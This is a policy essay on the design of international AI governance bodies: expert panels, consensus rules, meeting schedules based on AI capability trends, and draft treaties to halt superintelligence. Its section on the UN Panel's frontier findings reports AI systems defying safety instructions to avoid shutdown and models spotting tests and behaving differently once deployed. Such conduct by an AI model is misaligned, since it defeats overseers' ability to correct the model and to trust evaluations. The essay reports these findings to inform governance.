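The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute provided the secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the report came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

According to the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's leadership and "collectively had full discretion" over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International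 AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Advisers like Zhu could question a draft, but their governments could not veto it.

Nominating an adviser is a weak form of backing because it doesn't commit a government to anything in the text. Even so, the United States, which was among the 30 countries behind the first edition, declined to back the second, according to *Time* magazine. China took part in both. Because no government had to approve the text, the American decision did not delay publication.

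The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, written for the first edition, told the report's experts to state where experts agree, and where and why they do not. If contributors still disagreed after trying to reach consensus, they could note dissenting views in the report. Bommasani points out that they could also cite work that had not been peer reviewed if they judged it original, influential and open about its methods and limits. This matters in AI because developers and researchers often publish important results months before any journal could review them.

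Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but he distinguishes synthesis from forming a consensus. The Safety Report records what experts already agree on, whereas IPCC authors meet repeatedly to work out what they can say together, which sometimes creates new agreement. He wants NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference, to take on the task of forming a consensus. The conference has the researchers, but he concedes that its ties to the AI industry could raise concerns about outside pressure.

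### A panel appointed through the UN

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Under an IPCC-style rule, the United States could have delayed the Panel's first report, which appeared on 1 July.

Governments appoint the Panel but do not edit its findings, which are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments disagreed about this independence when they negotiated the Panel's mandate. Oweke, who represented developing countries in the talks, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Developed countries rejected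 any channel for government influence.

The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of member governments sets such rules. The Panel's freedom to set its own rules was therefore partly unintended, and governments could reconsider it when they review the Panel in 2027.

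Pressure could also come from technology companies and UN officials. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He adds that the head of the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, although governments did not want to entrust it to that office, which has policy interests of its own. Nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the first report. The staff who helped edit and draft it answered to the Panel on content.

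The Panel produced that report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Members affirmed a "broad consensus" but did not have to endorse every point. An arrangement like this was almost unavoidable, because even if each of the 40 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a finding, all of them would accept it only 67% of the time.

Readers of the UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report cannot tell how broad the consensus behind it was. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel smoothed over disagreement, although its mandate includes documenting such disagreement. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority views. They also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier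 AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Dignum is not hostile to the idea of the Panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. The group's criticism suggests that a report drafted without governments can still be biased by the choice of members.

### What the Panel reported on frontier risks

The Panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a model could behave well in an evaluation but differently afterwards.

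The evidence on cyber risk was more concrete. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The same skill helps defenders. Mozilla's developers, using advanced models, fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The Panel was more cautious about biological weapons. It reported studies showing that AI lowers the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but said that scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it left out chemical and biological risks in that domain. Governments that cannot edit a report can still limit it by deciding in advance what its authors may study.

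The Panel's main weakness is its evidence. It warned that developers largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. Yet Tucker and colleagues point out that many of the Panel's own claims about capabilities rest on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Access to the models would fix this, but approval by governments would not, because most governments have no better data.

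The Panel also came close to giving advice, although its mandate is to be "non-prescriptive". It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to cover them. In an approval session, delegates could have removed such sentences for exceeding the mandate. Some of them would have had a fair point, but delegates could also use the same argument to remove a finding they disliked.

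### Must scientific advisers agree among themselves?

Requiring experts to report by consensus can give each government an indirect veto, even if governments have no direct say over the text. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued over consensus reporting while designing a scientific advisory mechanism for the treaty. In August 2025 the chair of their working group presented a chart of the mechanism's reporting powers, modelled on the chemical weapons organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. Delegates then discussed what "consensus" would mean in the mechanism's reports but reached no firm conclusion, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

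The BWC Working Group has still not settled the role of consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair set the issue aside on the first day of the August 2026 session so that delegates could make progress on others. It was still unresolved when the session ended, with only the December session left.

On 19 August, delegates provisionally agreed that the advisers would report to the parties every year and produce a five-year compilation for each review conference. Some had wanted annual reports, while others had wanted only the five-yearly review conference to consider the science. Delegates had long agreed that experts would serve as individuals, but they did not settle what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

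Requiring consensus among expert advisers makes their findings hard to dismiss as the view of one camp, and it protects a minority of scientists who may turn out to be right. But in a body that covers weapons, an expert may depend on a government for a job or a laboratory. That government could block a finding through its expert while claiming to have stayed out of the science.

Governments do not have to approve the advice of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board before anyone can read it. The board's 25 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the Director-General appoints them from candidates nominated by member states. They report to the Director-General, who passes their advice to governments with comments. Governments can ignore the advice.

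### Does approval make governments act?

The best argument for having governments approve the findings is that it settles the facts before they negotiate over what to do. In December 2023 the parties to the Paris Agreement repeated the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030. They didn't need to argue over the number because their own delegates had approved it a few months earlier.

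Governments that approve a finding may still refuse to support it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" that report. Governments may also leave a body whose findings they have approved. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, after American delegates had helped to approve its summaries for more than 30 years.

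Governments have also acted on science they never approved. Expert panels write the assessments for the Montreal Protocol without line-by-line approval, and the parties have repeatedly tightened limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in response. In 2018 the OPCW's Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice on new types of nerve agent, and the next year member states added such agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. The procedure probably mattered less than cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals in the first case and a nerve-agent poisoning in the English city of Salisbury in the second.

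The record on AI is short and discouraging. The New Delhi declaration did not mention catastrophic harm, although the Safety Report had come out that month. In July the Panel presented its report to governments in Geneva in a one-hour session, according to the UN programme. The Dialogue's areas of emerging convergence did not include frontier risks. If the same governments had negotiated the texts, they would probably have weakened the passages on frontier risks, though defenders of approval could argue that governments ignored the findings because they had no part in adopting them.

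A better test would compare the IPCC passages that governments approved with those they cut, and check which findings later appeared in national laws and budgets. If the approved findings led to more action than the cut ones on equally costly subjects, the argument for ownership would be much stronger. The evidence so far suggests that approval helps governments agree on how to word the facts, but that what they do depends more on the cost of acting and on domestic pressure.

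### A role for governments without a veto

Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for climate science. The Panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if governments took a year to approve a report, the newest agents could by then complete tasks about three to eight times as long as those in the report. An IPCC cycle of six or seven years would be far too slow. Governments could approve a short annual summary more quickly, but any one of them could still block it at the approval session.

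One compromise is to let governments vote on the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political support. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus but could approve it by two thirds if necessary, with dissenting opinions noted. No single state could then block the report. But two thirds of the council could also delete a correct finding, and readers could not tell from the vote whether the evidence supports the text.

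Governments can influence what the experts study without controlling the findings. They could submit questions at the start of each year and comment on a draft by a fixed date. The experts would publish the comments with their replies, so a government that wanted a passage removed would have to give its reasons in public. The report would appear on schedule whether or not anyone objected. Each government would then have, say, three months to state which findings it accepted, which it disputed and what it intended to do.

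Asking governments to reply to the findings would give them less ownership of those findings than line-by-line approval would, because a government could reply that it had "taken note" of everything. The founders could make evasion more visible by requiring a separate answer on each main finding. A leading AI power might still refuse to answer, but it could not keep the finding from the other governments.

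The experts would need a similar rule for their own disagreements. A panel of 40 could report how its members split instead of claiming broad consensus. It might write that 31 members considered current tests unable to rule out a dangerous capability, 6 considered them adequate and 3 took no position. Each group would add a paragraph explaining its reasons. Companies and governments would quote the six when it suited them, but readers could see how many experts held that view and judge their evidence, which they cannot do if the panel does not publish the disagreement.

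## How often should the body meet, and what applies between meetings?

A review body for frontier AI should meet at least once a year, and a minority of its members should be able to call a meeting sooner. Weapons treaties usually have reviews every five years, but no one can usefully forecast AI that far ahead. The rule for what applies after a failed meeting matters more than how often the body meets. If limits stay in force until members replace them, a failed meeting doesn't end them, as it could if they had expiry dates.

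### Waiting until 2031 or 2032

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty will next review it in 2031, although some wanted an earlier date. The Covid pandemic delayed the 2020 review to 2022, and the parties then shortened the next cycle from five years to four. On 21 May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet, offered them a choice between another four-year cycle and a return to five. The Netherlands and 30 other states proposed a conference in 2030 with two preparatory sessions instead of three. According to the United Nations transcript, the plan left 2027 free for preparation. The second session would be close to the conference but at least six months before it, to give the next president time to consult governments.

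The next morning the parties settled on 2031, which Viet said had the most support (United Nations, *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties*, 2026). Elbahtimy was surprised that the sponsors made the proposal, since basic consultations would have shown them that it lacked support.

Workload is a poor explanation for the refusal. If preparatory sessions last two weeks and the conference four, the Dutch plan needed eight weeks of meetings in four years and the adopted plan needs ten in five, so both average two weeks a year. An earlier review probably would not have gone better, because the shortened cycle that ended in 2026 also produced no final document. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT preparatory committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025) blames the nuclear-armed states' refusal to disarm, which a new calendar would not change.

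The biological weapons talks face a similar wait. In August 2026 their chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that the group might have to find measures that the 2027 review conference could put into effect immediately. CBW Events reports that if that conference only started a process, states might have to wait until the next one, in 2032, to implement the results. The parties also meet every year, but they disagree about how much the annual meeting should be allowed to do.

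The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a much shorter interval between sessions. CADE notes that the second is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first.

### How far AI moves between reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months.

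Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put it at about seven months since 2019. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months in June. METR published an update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new figure as about 3.6 months.

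| Time between meetings | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months (UN Dialogue, 2026 to 2027) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 6.9 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
| 4 years | 116 times | 4,096 times | about 10,300 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 32,768 times | about 104,000 times |

If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles 3 times in one year, an eightfold increase, and 15 times in five years. An eightfold increase can let a system do kinds of work that delegates had no reason to discuss at their last meeting, though it does not make the system eight times as dangerous.

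### Why a five-year extrapolation is unsafe

According to Faisal, leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling 40 hours fifteen times would give 1.3 million hours, or about 650 years of full-time work for one person. No one can time a person on such a task, so the result has no clear meaning.

The table's bottom row also shows how sensitive the forecast is to the doubling time, which may keep changing. In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. But an 11-week study of one company is weak evidence about energy, chips or money in 2031.

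Even one-year forecasts have been poor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by December, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured one at about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too low.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

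The trend also comes mostly from software tasks whose results a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included work that needs more judgment, such as designing new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. By that estimate, their horizon on everyday research is less than a tenth of a working week, and closing the gap would take over a year at the four-month doubling rate.

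Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that progress on real work is far slower than the METR trend implies. His case is strongest for reliable performance. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

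METR's measure has also been near its ceiling for much of 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and others that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could only place the model's horizon between about 5 and 66 hours. That range covers more than a year of progress at the four-month rate. METR has since added longer tasks, but few people have the time to complete them for comparison. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

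The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

None of these doubts supports a five-year cycle. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow 380-fold between reviews. An annual meeting would waste a few days of members' time if progress stalled, but if progress continues, waiting until 2031 could leave them relying on rules written for systems that developers replaced years earlier.

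### Annual sessions and a standing council

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year and can tighten its limits at each meeting. An annual session is the simplest option, but it takes up officials' time, and the same dispute can recur every year. The parties to the conventional weapons treaty, for example, argued about observers at successive annual meetings.

An extra meeting may add no negotiating time if the number of working days is fixed. The biological weapons group added a session in February 2026, but the parties had already set the number of working days for the year, so the group took a week from its August session. In August, Meyer divided the talks into parallel groups to save time. Some small delegations told CBW Events that they could not follow them all because they often had only one person available. Donors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend.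 An AI body would need a similar fund, and it could schedule its main negotiations one after another so that a single delegate can attend them all.

Frequent meetings also weaken deadlines. CBW Events observes that negotiators make their final compromises only when time is very short. A delegate who can return to the question in a year has less reason to give way. The body could schedule particular decisions for particular years, so that delegates cannot postpone every item.

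A standing council can act between annual sessions. The Executive Council of the chemical weapons organisation gave Syria a 90-day deadline in July 2020, three months after investigators had published their first report. But 152 of the organisation's 193 members have no vote on the Council, and those that do need diplomats who can attend several sessions a year in The Hague. A small state could share a technical adviser with its neighbours, but without a seat it would still depend on others to speak for it.

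### Special sessions and automatic triggers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a special session, which must open within 30 days if a third of the members support the request. Members used this procedure to convene the June 2018 session on Syria. The threshold keeps a few members from constantly summoning the rest. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a single party can call for a consultative meeting, and Russia did so in 2022 to press its accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. Delegates prepared for and held the meeting but reached no agreement on the accusations. For an AI body, a quarter or a third of the members seems a reasonable threshold, as long as the states with leading developers cannot prevent a session by staying away.

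A trigger starts a review when a defined event occurs. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and the organization's Director-General can convene an emergency committee. The Covid-19 committee first met on 22 January 2020 and split over whether to declare an emergency, then met again on 30 January and recommended declaring one. Such triggers depend on honest reporting, but a government that expects travel bans has a reason to delay, as would one that expects limits on its AI companies.

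New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, had a trigger based on capability. If either side believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, which guaranteed a discussion but not a decision. The United States wanted to discuss Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, but Russia maintained that the treaty did not cover them.

For AI, the founders could require a review when independent testers find that a system has passed a set level on a dangerous task. If time horizons double every four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 in measuring one would shift the trigger by about five months in either direction, which is tolerable compared with waiting five years. Access to unreleased systems is a larger problem. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, so a trigger that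 applied only to public models would come too late. Testers would need access before release, and the body would still need a fixed annual meeting in case nobody reported anything.

### Limits that expire and limits that continue

An expiry date forces a decision but does not ensure a good one. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension in February 2021, two days before the deadline. They had no replacement when it ran out in February 2026, so the limit lapsed. A working paper for the 2026 nuclear review conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), noted the lapse with concern, but the conference could not restore the limit.

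Letting a restriction expire helps the states that are content with no limit. In the earlier example of five states, letting the existing restriction expire before the talks would weaken the result under unanimity from 3 to 2. Russia's 2017 veto could end the joint investigation in Syria only because the team's mandate was about to expire.

Expiry works better when most members want to continue and can decide by majority, as at the 1995 conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also suits emergency powers, because a reluctant government can more easily accept a measure it knows will end unless members renew it.

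A limit that continues until members vote to change it can survive deadlock, but a member that sees no prospect of changing it may leave. In 1982, members of the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. Changing the limit takes three quarters of the votes, which supporters of whaling have never won, so the moratorium still stands after more than 40 years. However, Norway lodged an objection and continues to hunt whales, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

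Founders can also make a limit the fallback, so that a veto supports it. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it decided that they would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September. Russia and China opposed this and dispute its legality, but they could not veto it because the sanctions returned without a new vote.

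A fixed limit on AI can become obsolete. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same performance. After five years, they could match a model trained at the threshold with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the rule would no longer cover the systems it was meant to cover.

The founders could therefore write future steps into the original agreement, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with their phase-out dates. The threshold might fall by half each year unless two thirds of the members voted to stop the cut. Members who wanted a weaker rule would have to win that vote, and if a meeting failed, the next cut would still take effect. If efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the rule would begin to cover ordinary models, so the body would need to check the schedule every year.

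## What rules do AI agreements and draft treaties contain, and how would they work?

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, leaves most of its voting rules for later and was still not in force by late October 2026. Two draft treaties that would halt the most dangerous AI development have detailed but nearly opposite rules. One sets up a 15-seat council that decides by simple majority, with no vetoes. The other puts the United States and China in charge and requires them to agree. In an emergency, the majority rule makes it easier to keep a tighter limit, while the consensus rule gives the two leading powers less reason to leave the treaty.

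### A convention that has yet to choose its voting rule

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The parties would meet as a Conference to discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes (Council of Europe, 2024). They must adopt the Conference's rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention entering into force. Those rules could allow votes on later decisions, but any party could block the rules until the others agreed to require consensus for those decisions too. The convention has no fallback if the parties miss the deadline.

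Other powers of the Conference depend on that choice. For example, it may restrict the participation of a party that has lost its membership in the Council of Europe over serious human rights violations. If the parties choose consensus for all decisions, that party could block the restriction.

The convention sets thresholds for a few decisions. Meetings have no fixed schedule, but a majority of the parties can call one. An amendment needs approval from the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member states, and then acceptance by every party. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. China was absent from the talks, so any party could block it from joining.

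Even if the Conference voted, it would have little influence over frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly does not apply to systems still in research and development. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine intends to take "other appropriate measures". Each party must assess for itself whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

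These gaps come from the negotiations. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the European Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible text with many signatories to an ambitious one with few. They could accept this flexibility because the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway. The United States, backed by Britain, Canada and Japan, pressed for flexibility on private companies. Only the 46 member states could vote in the negotiating committee, but Hoxtell found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks without a vote. The members wanted American participation, which gave the United States more influence than a vote would have.

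### One ratification out of five

In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027, and the parties could then take until spring 2028 to agree on their decision-making rules.

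Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from a Hungarian financial news site, suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification often requires a parliamentary vote and new domestic rules, which take time. Governments may also hesitate to start the Conference because it could, over time, develop shared expectations of what the convention requires. A government that has only signed gets credit for supporting the treaty and keeps most of its freedom, although it must not defeat the treaty's purpose.

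If the second reason is right, some governments are wary even of a body that can only make recommendations. But the evidence is weak, because a government may be slow to ratify because it is reluctant or because it is busy.

### Fifteen seats and no veto

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to stop developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. In September 2025 its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and offer it as an illustration. In November 2025 four members of MIRI's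 technical governance team published a different version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Both also require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The drafts differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

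| | 15-seat draft (September 2025) | US–China draft (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary decisions | Consensus for 24 hours, then a simple majority | Consensus |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Simple majority | Consensus |
| Exempting a run from the ban | Two thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes it |
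| Approving a supervised run | Automatic after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency asks for more time | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |

Article III of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also require all parties to meet in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each. The conference would elect ten members of the 15-seat council for two-year terms, adopt the budget and set overall policy. The article requires a majority of parties to attend but does not specify the majority needed to pass a decision, which could cause a dispute over the first budget.

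The 15-seat draft provides for a 24-hour search for consensus, similar to the chemical weapons treaty's rule, but if that fails, a decision needs only a simple majority instead of two thirds. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France have permanent seats, but if all 15 members vote, eight elected states could outvote all five.

The drafters included the five permanent seats because they think the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed without the original nuclear powers as central partners. They designed the council for a world in which many governments already accept that superintelligence is an urgent danger. They acknowledge that governments may not trust an international agency with so much authority, or may doubt that it would stay independent of its most powerful members.

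There is some historical reason to doubt that a great power would accept rules without a veto if it expected to be outvoted. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to outvote it, and rejected the plan. It also objected that the United States would keep its bombs while the controls were being set up, so the veto was only part of the dispute.

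Amending the 15-seat draft would be much harder than making decisions under it. Under Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others consider it, and then all parties must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Either way, one party can block it. Changing the voting rules takes an amendment, so a state that joins because of those rules could block any change to them. However, the parties could not easily correct a rule that turned out badly.

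Article XIV also calls for a review conference every three years. Because the council and the annual conference would handle the most urgent changes, a failed review would leave the ban and the power to adjust it intact, which is a better fallback than the nuclear reviews offer.

### Why give two states a veto?

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement needs both the United States and China because most frontier AI development happens there. They expect a coalition led by the two to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to pressure those that refuse. They argue that a small council can change limits faster because fewer governments have to agree. Because the two powers distrust each other, each would keep its own inspectors and intelligence work instead of relying on a central agency.

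A veto would do less harm in this agreement than it has at the nuclear reviews, because the ban on large training runs would already be in place. The ban would continue even if the two powers later disagreed about everything, and they would both have to consent to loosening it. This is a good fallback for a state that fears superintelligence more than falling behind.

More efficient training would weaken the protection, as it would with any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, so after two years a permitted training run could match one that needs nine times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. If some of that research continues anyway, the council has to keep lowering the limit, and a veto of any reduction becomes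 dangerous.

Speed is a weaker argument for a council of two governments than it seems, because a larger council can decide by majority vote. Two governments can reach consensus faster than 15 can, but either one can block a change. If each government has an independent 80% chance of supporting a change, both members of a council of two will support it 64% of the time, while a majority of a council of 15 will support it more than 99% of the time. Real governments follow their allies, so the true gap is smaller.

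### The case against it from everyone else

Under the US–China draft, a government outside the council would have 120 days to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips on its territory and move the chips into declared facilities. Its companies could start a supervised training run only after showing the technical body their code and data and getting approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. A French developer, for example, would need permission from the home governments of its two main groups of competitors, and France would have no vote on the rules.

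The two powers may also share an interest in protecting their lead. Under the US–China draft, an exemption from the ban passes unless it is vetoed. The United States and China could therefore let each other's exemptions pass while refusing to let anyone else catch up. If the resulting systems endangered the whole world, 190 other governments would have had no say in taking that risk. The 15-seat draft makes such a bargain harder because two thirds of the council must approve an exemption.

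The council in the US–China draft approves inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so Article III appears to let either power block an inspection of itself. A blocked inspection may matter little to the other power, which has satellites, spies and its own inspectors. But most countries have far weaker means of investigating for themselves, so they depend on joint inspections much more than the two council members do.

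Scher and colleagues expect the council to expand to other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. These could include the Netherlands, where the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines is based. But adding a member would require consensus, so either power could block a candidate it thought would side with the other. The draft lets the council invite selected parties to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they could not vote.

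Defenders of the US–China draft can point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined despite the special status of the five nuclear powers. Unlike that treaty, the US–China draft applies its ban to the leading powers from the start. Only the council members would pay for the regular budget, but a poor country with no AI industry may care more about having a say in decisions than about saving money.

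A state that stays out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. The United States and the European Communities closed the Uruguay Round in a similar way, by making refusal worse for the other countries. Such pressure can get governments to sign, but it gives them little reason to report what they know or to search hard for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues expect that, without worldwide enforcement, the next most advanced country would catch up with a paused United States and China within a couple of years. If they are right, the two powers would need the excluded states' active help.

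Two changes could meet some of these objections without removing either veto. A third of the parties could have the right to start an inspection anywhere, much as ten OSCE states can start an inquiry. Exemptions from the ban could require the support of a conference of all parties, so the United States and China could not grant them on their own. Either change would make the agreement less attractive to the two powers, but it would only add a check on what they may do and would not let other states impose new limits on them.

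### A lower limit and one objection

Suppose researchers find a training method that gives the same performance with a third of the computation. The director-general, who heads the technical staff in both drafts, decides that waiting is a security risk and immediately lowers the training limit from 10^24 operations to a third of that. The United States objects because one of its companies is preparing a training run between the old and new limits. Both drafts allow such emergency changes for 30 days, after which they continue only if the council approves them.

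In the 15-seat draft, the council first spends 24 hours looking for consensus. If the United States still objects, the council votes. The text requires a quorum of ten and a majority of members present and voting. Keeping the lower limit therefore takes eight votes if all 15 members vote, six if only ten attend and all vote, and four if four of those ten abstain. The drafters' notes instead describe a majority of council members, which would always mean eight votes. Founders would have to settle this before the first emergency, because by then every member would favour the reading that suited it.

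The quorum also creates a loophole. If all 15 members vote, opponents need eight votes to defeat the change, but six members can defeat it by staying away. The council cannot act with only nine members present, so the lower limit would lapse after 30 days. The founders could close the loophole by letting an emergency change continue until the council has a quorum and votes on it.

In the US–China draft, the American objection alone is enough to restore the old limit after 30 days, even if China and every other party want to keep the lower one. The better reading is that the change stands for the full 30 days. An objector might claim that it can end the change sooner, because each council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but that would make the emergency power almost useless.

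But the American company's run would fall between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, so Chinese inspectors would have to approve it in writing, and they could refuse. The United States could refuse Chinese runs in the same way. This veto would defeat the general rule and leave the two powers to argue over each run. They might block all of each other's training, which would be safe but would forgo the benefits of that training. They might also trade approvals, and then no third country could object.

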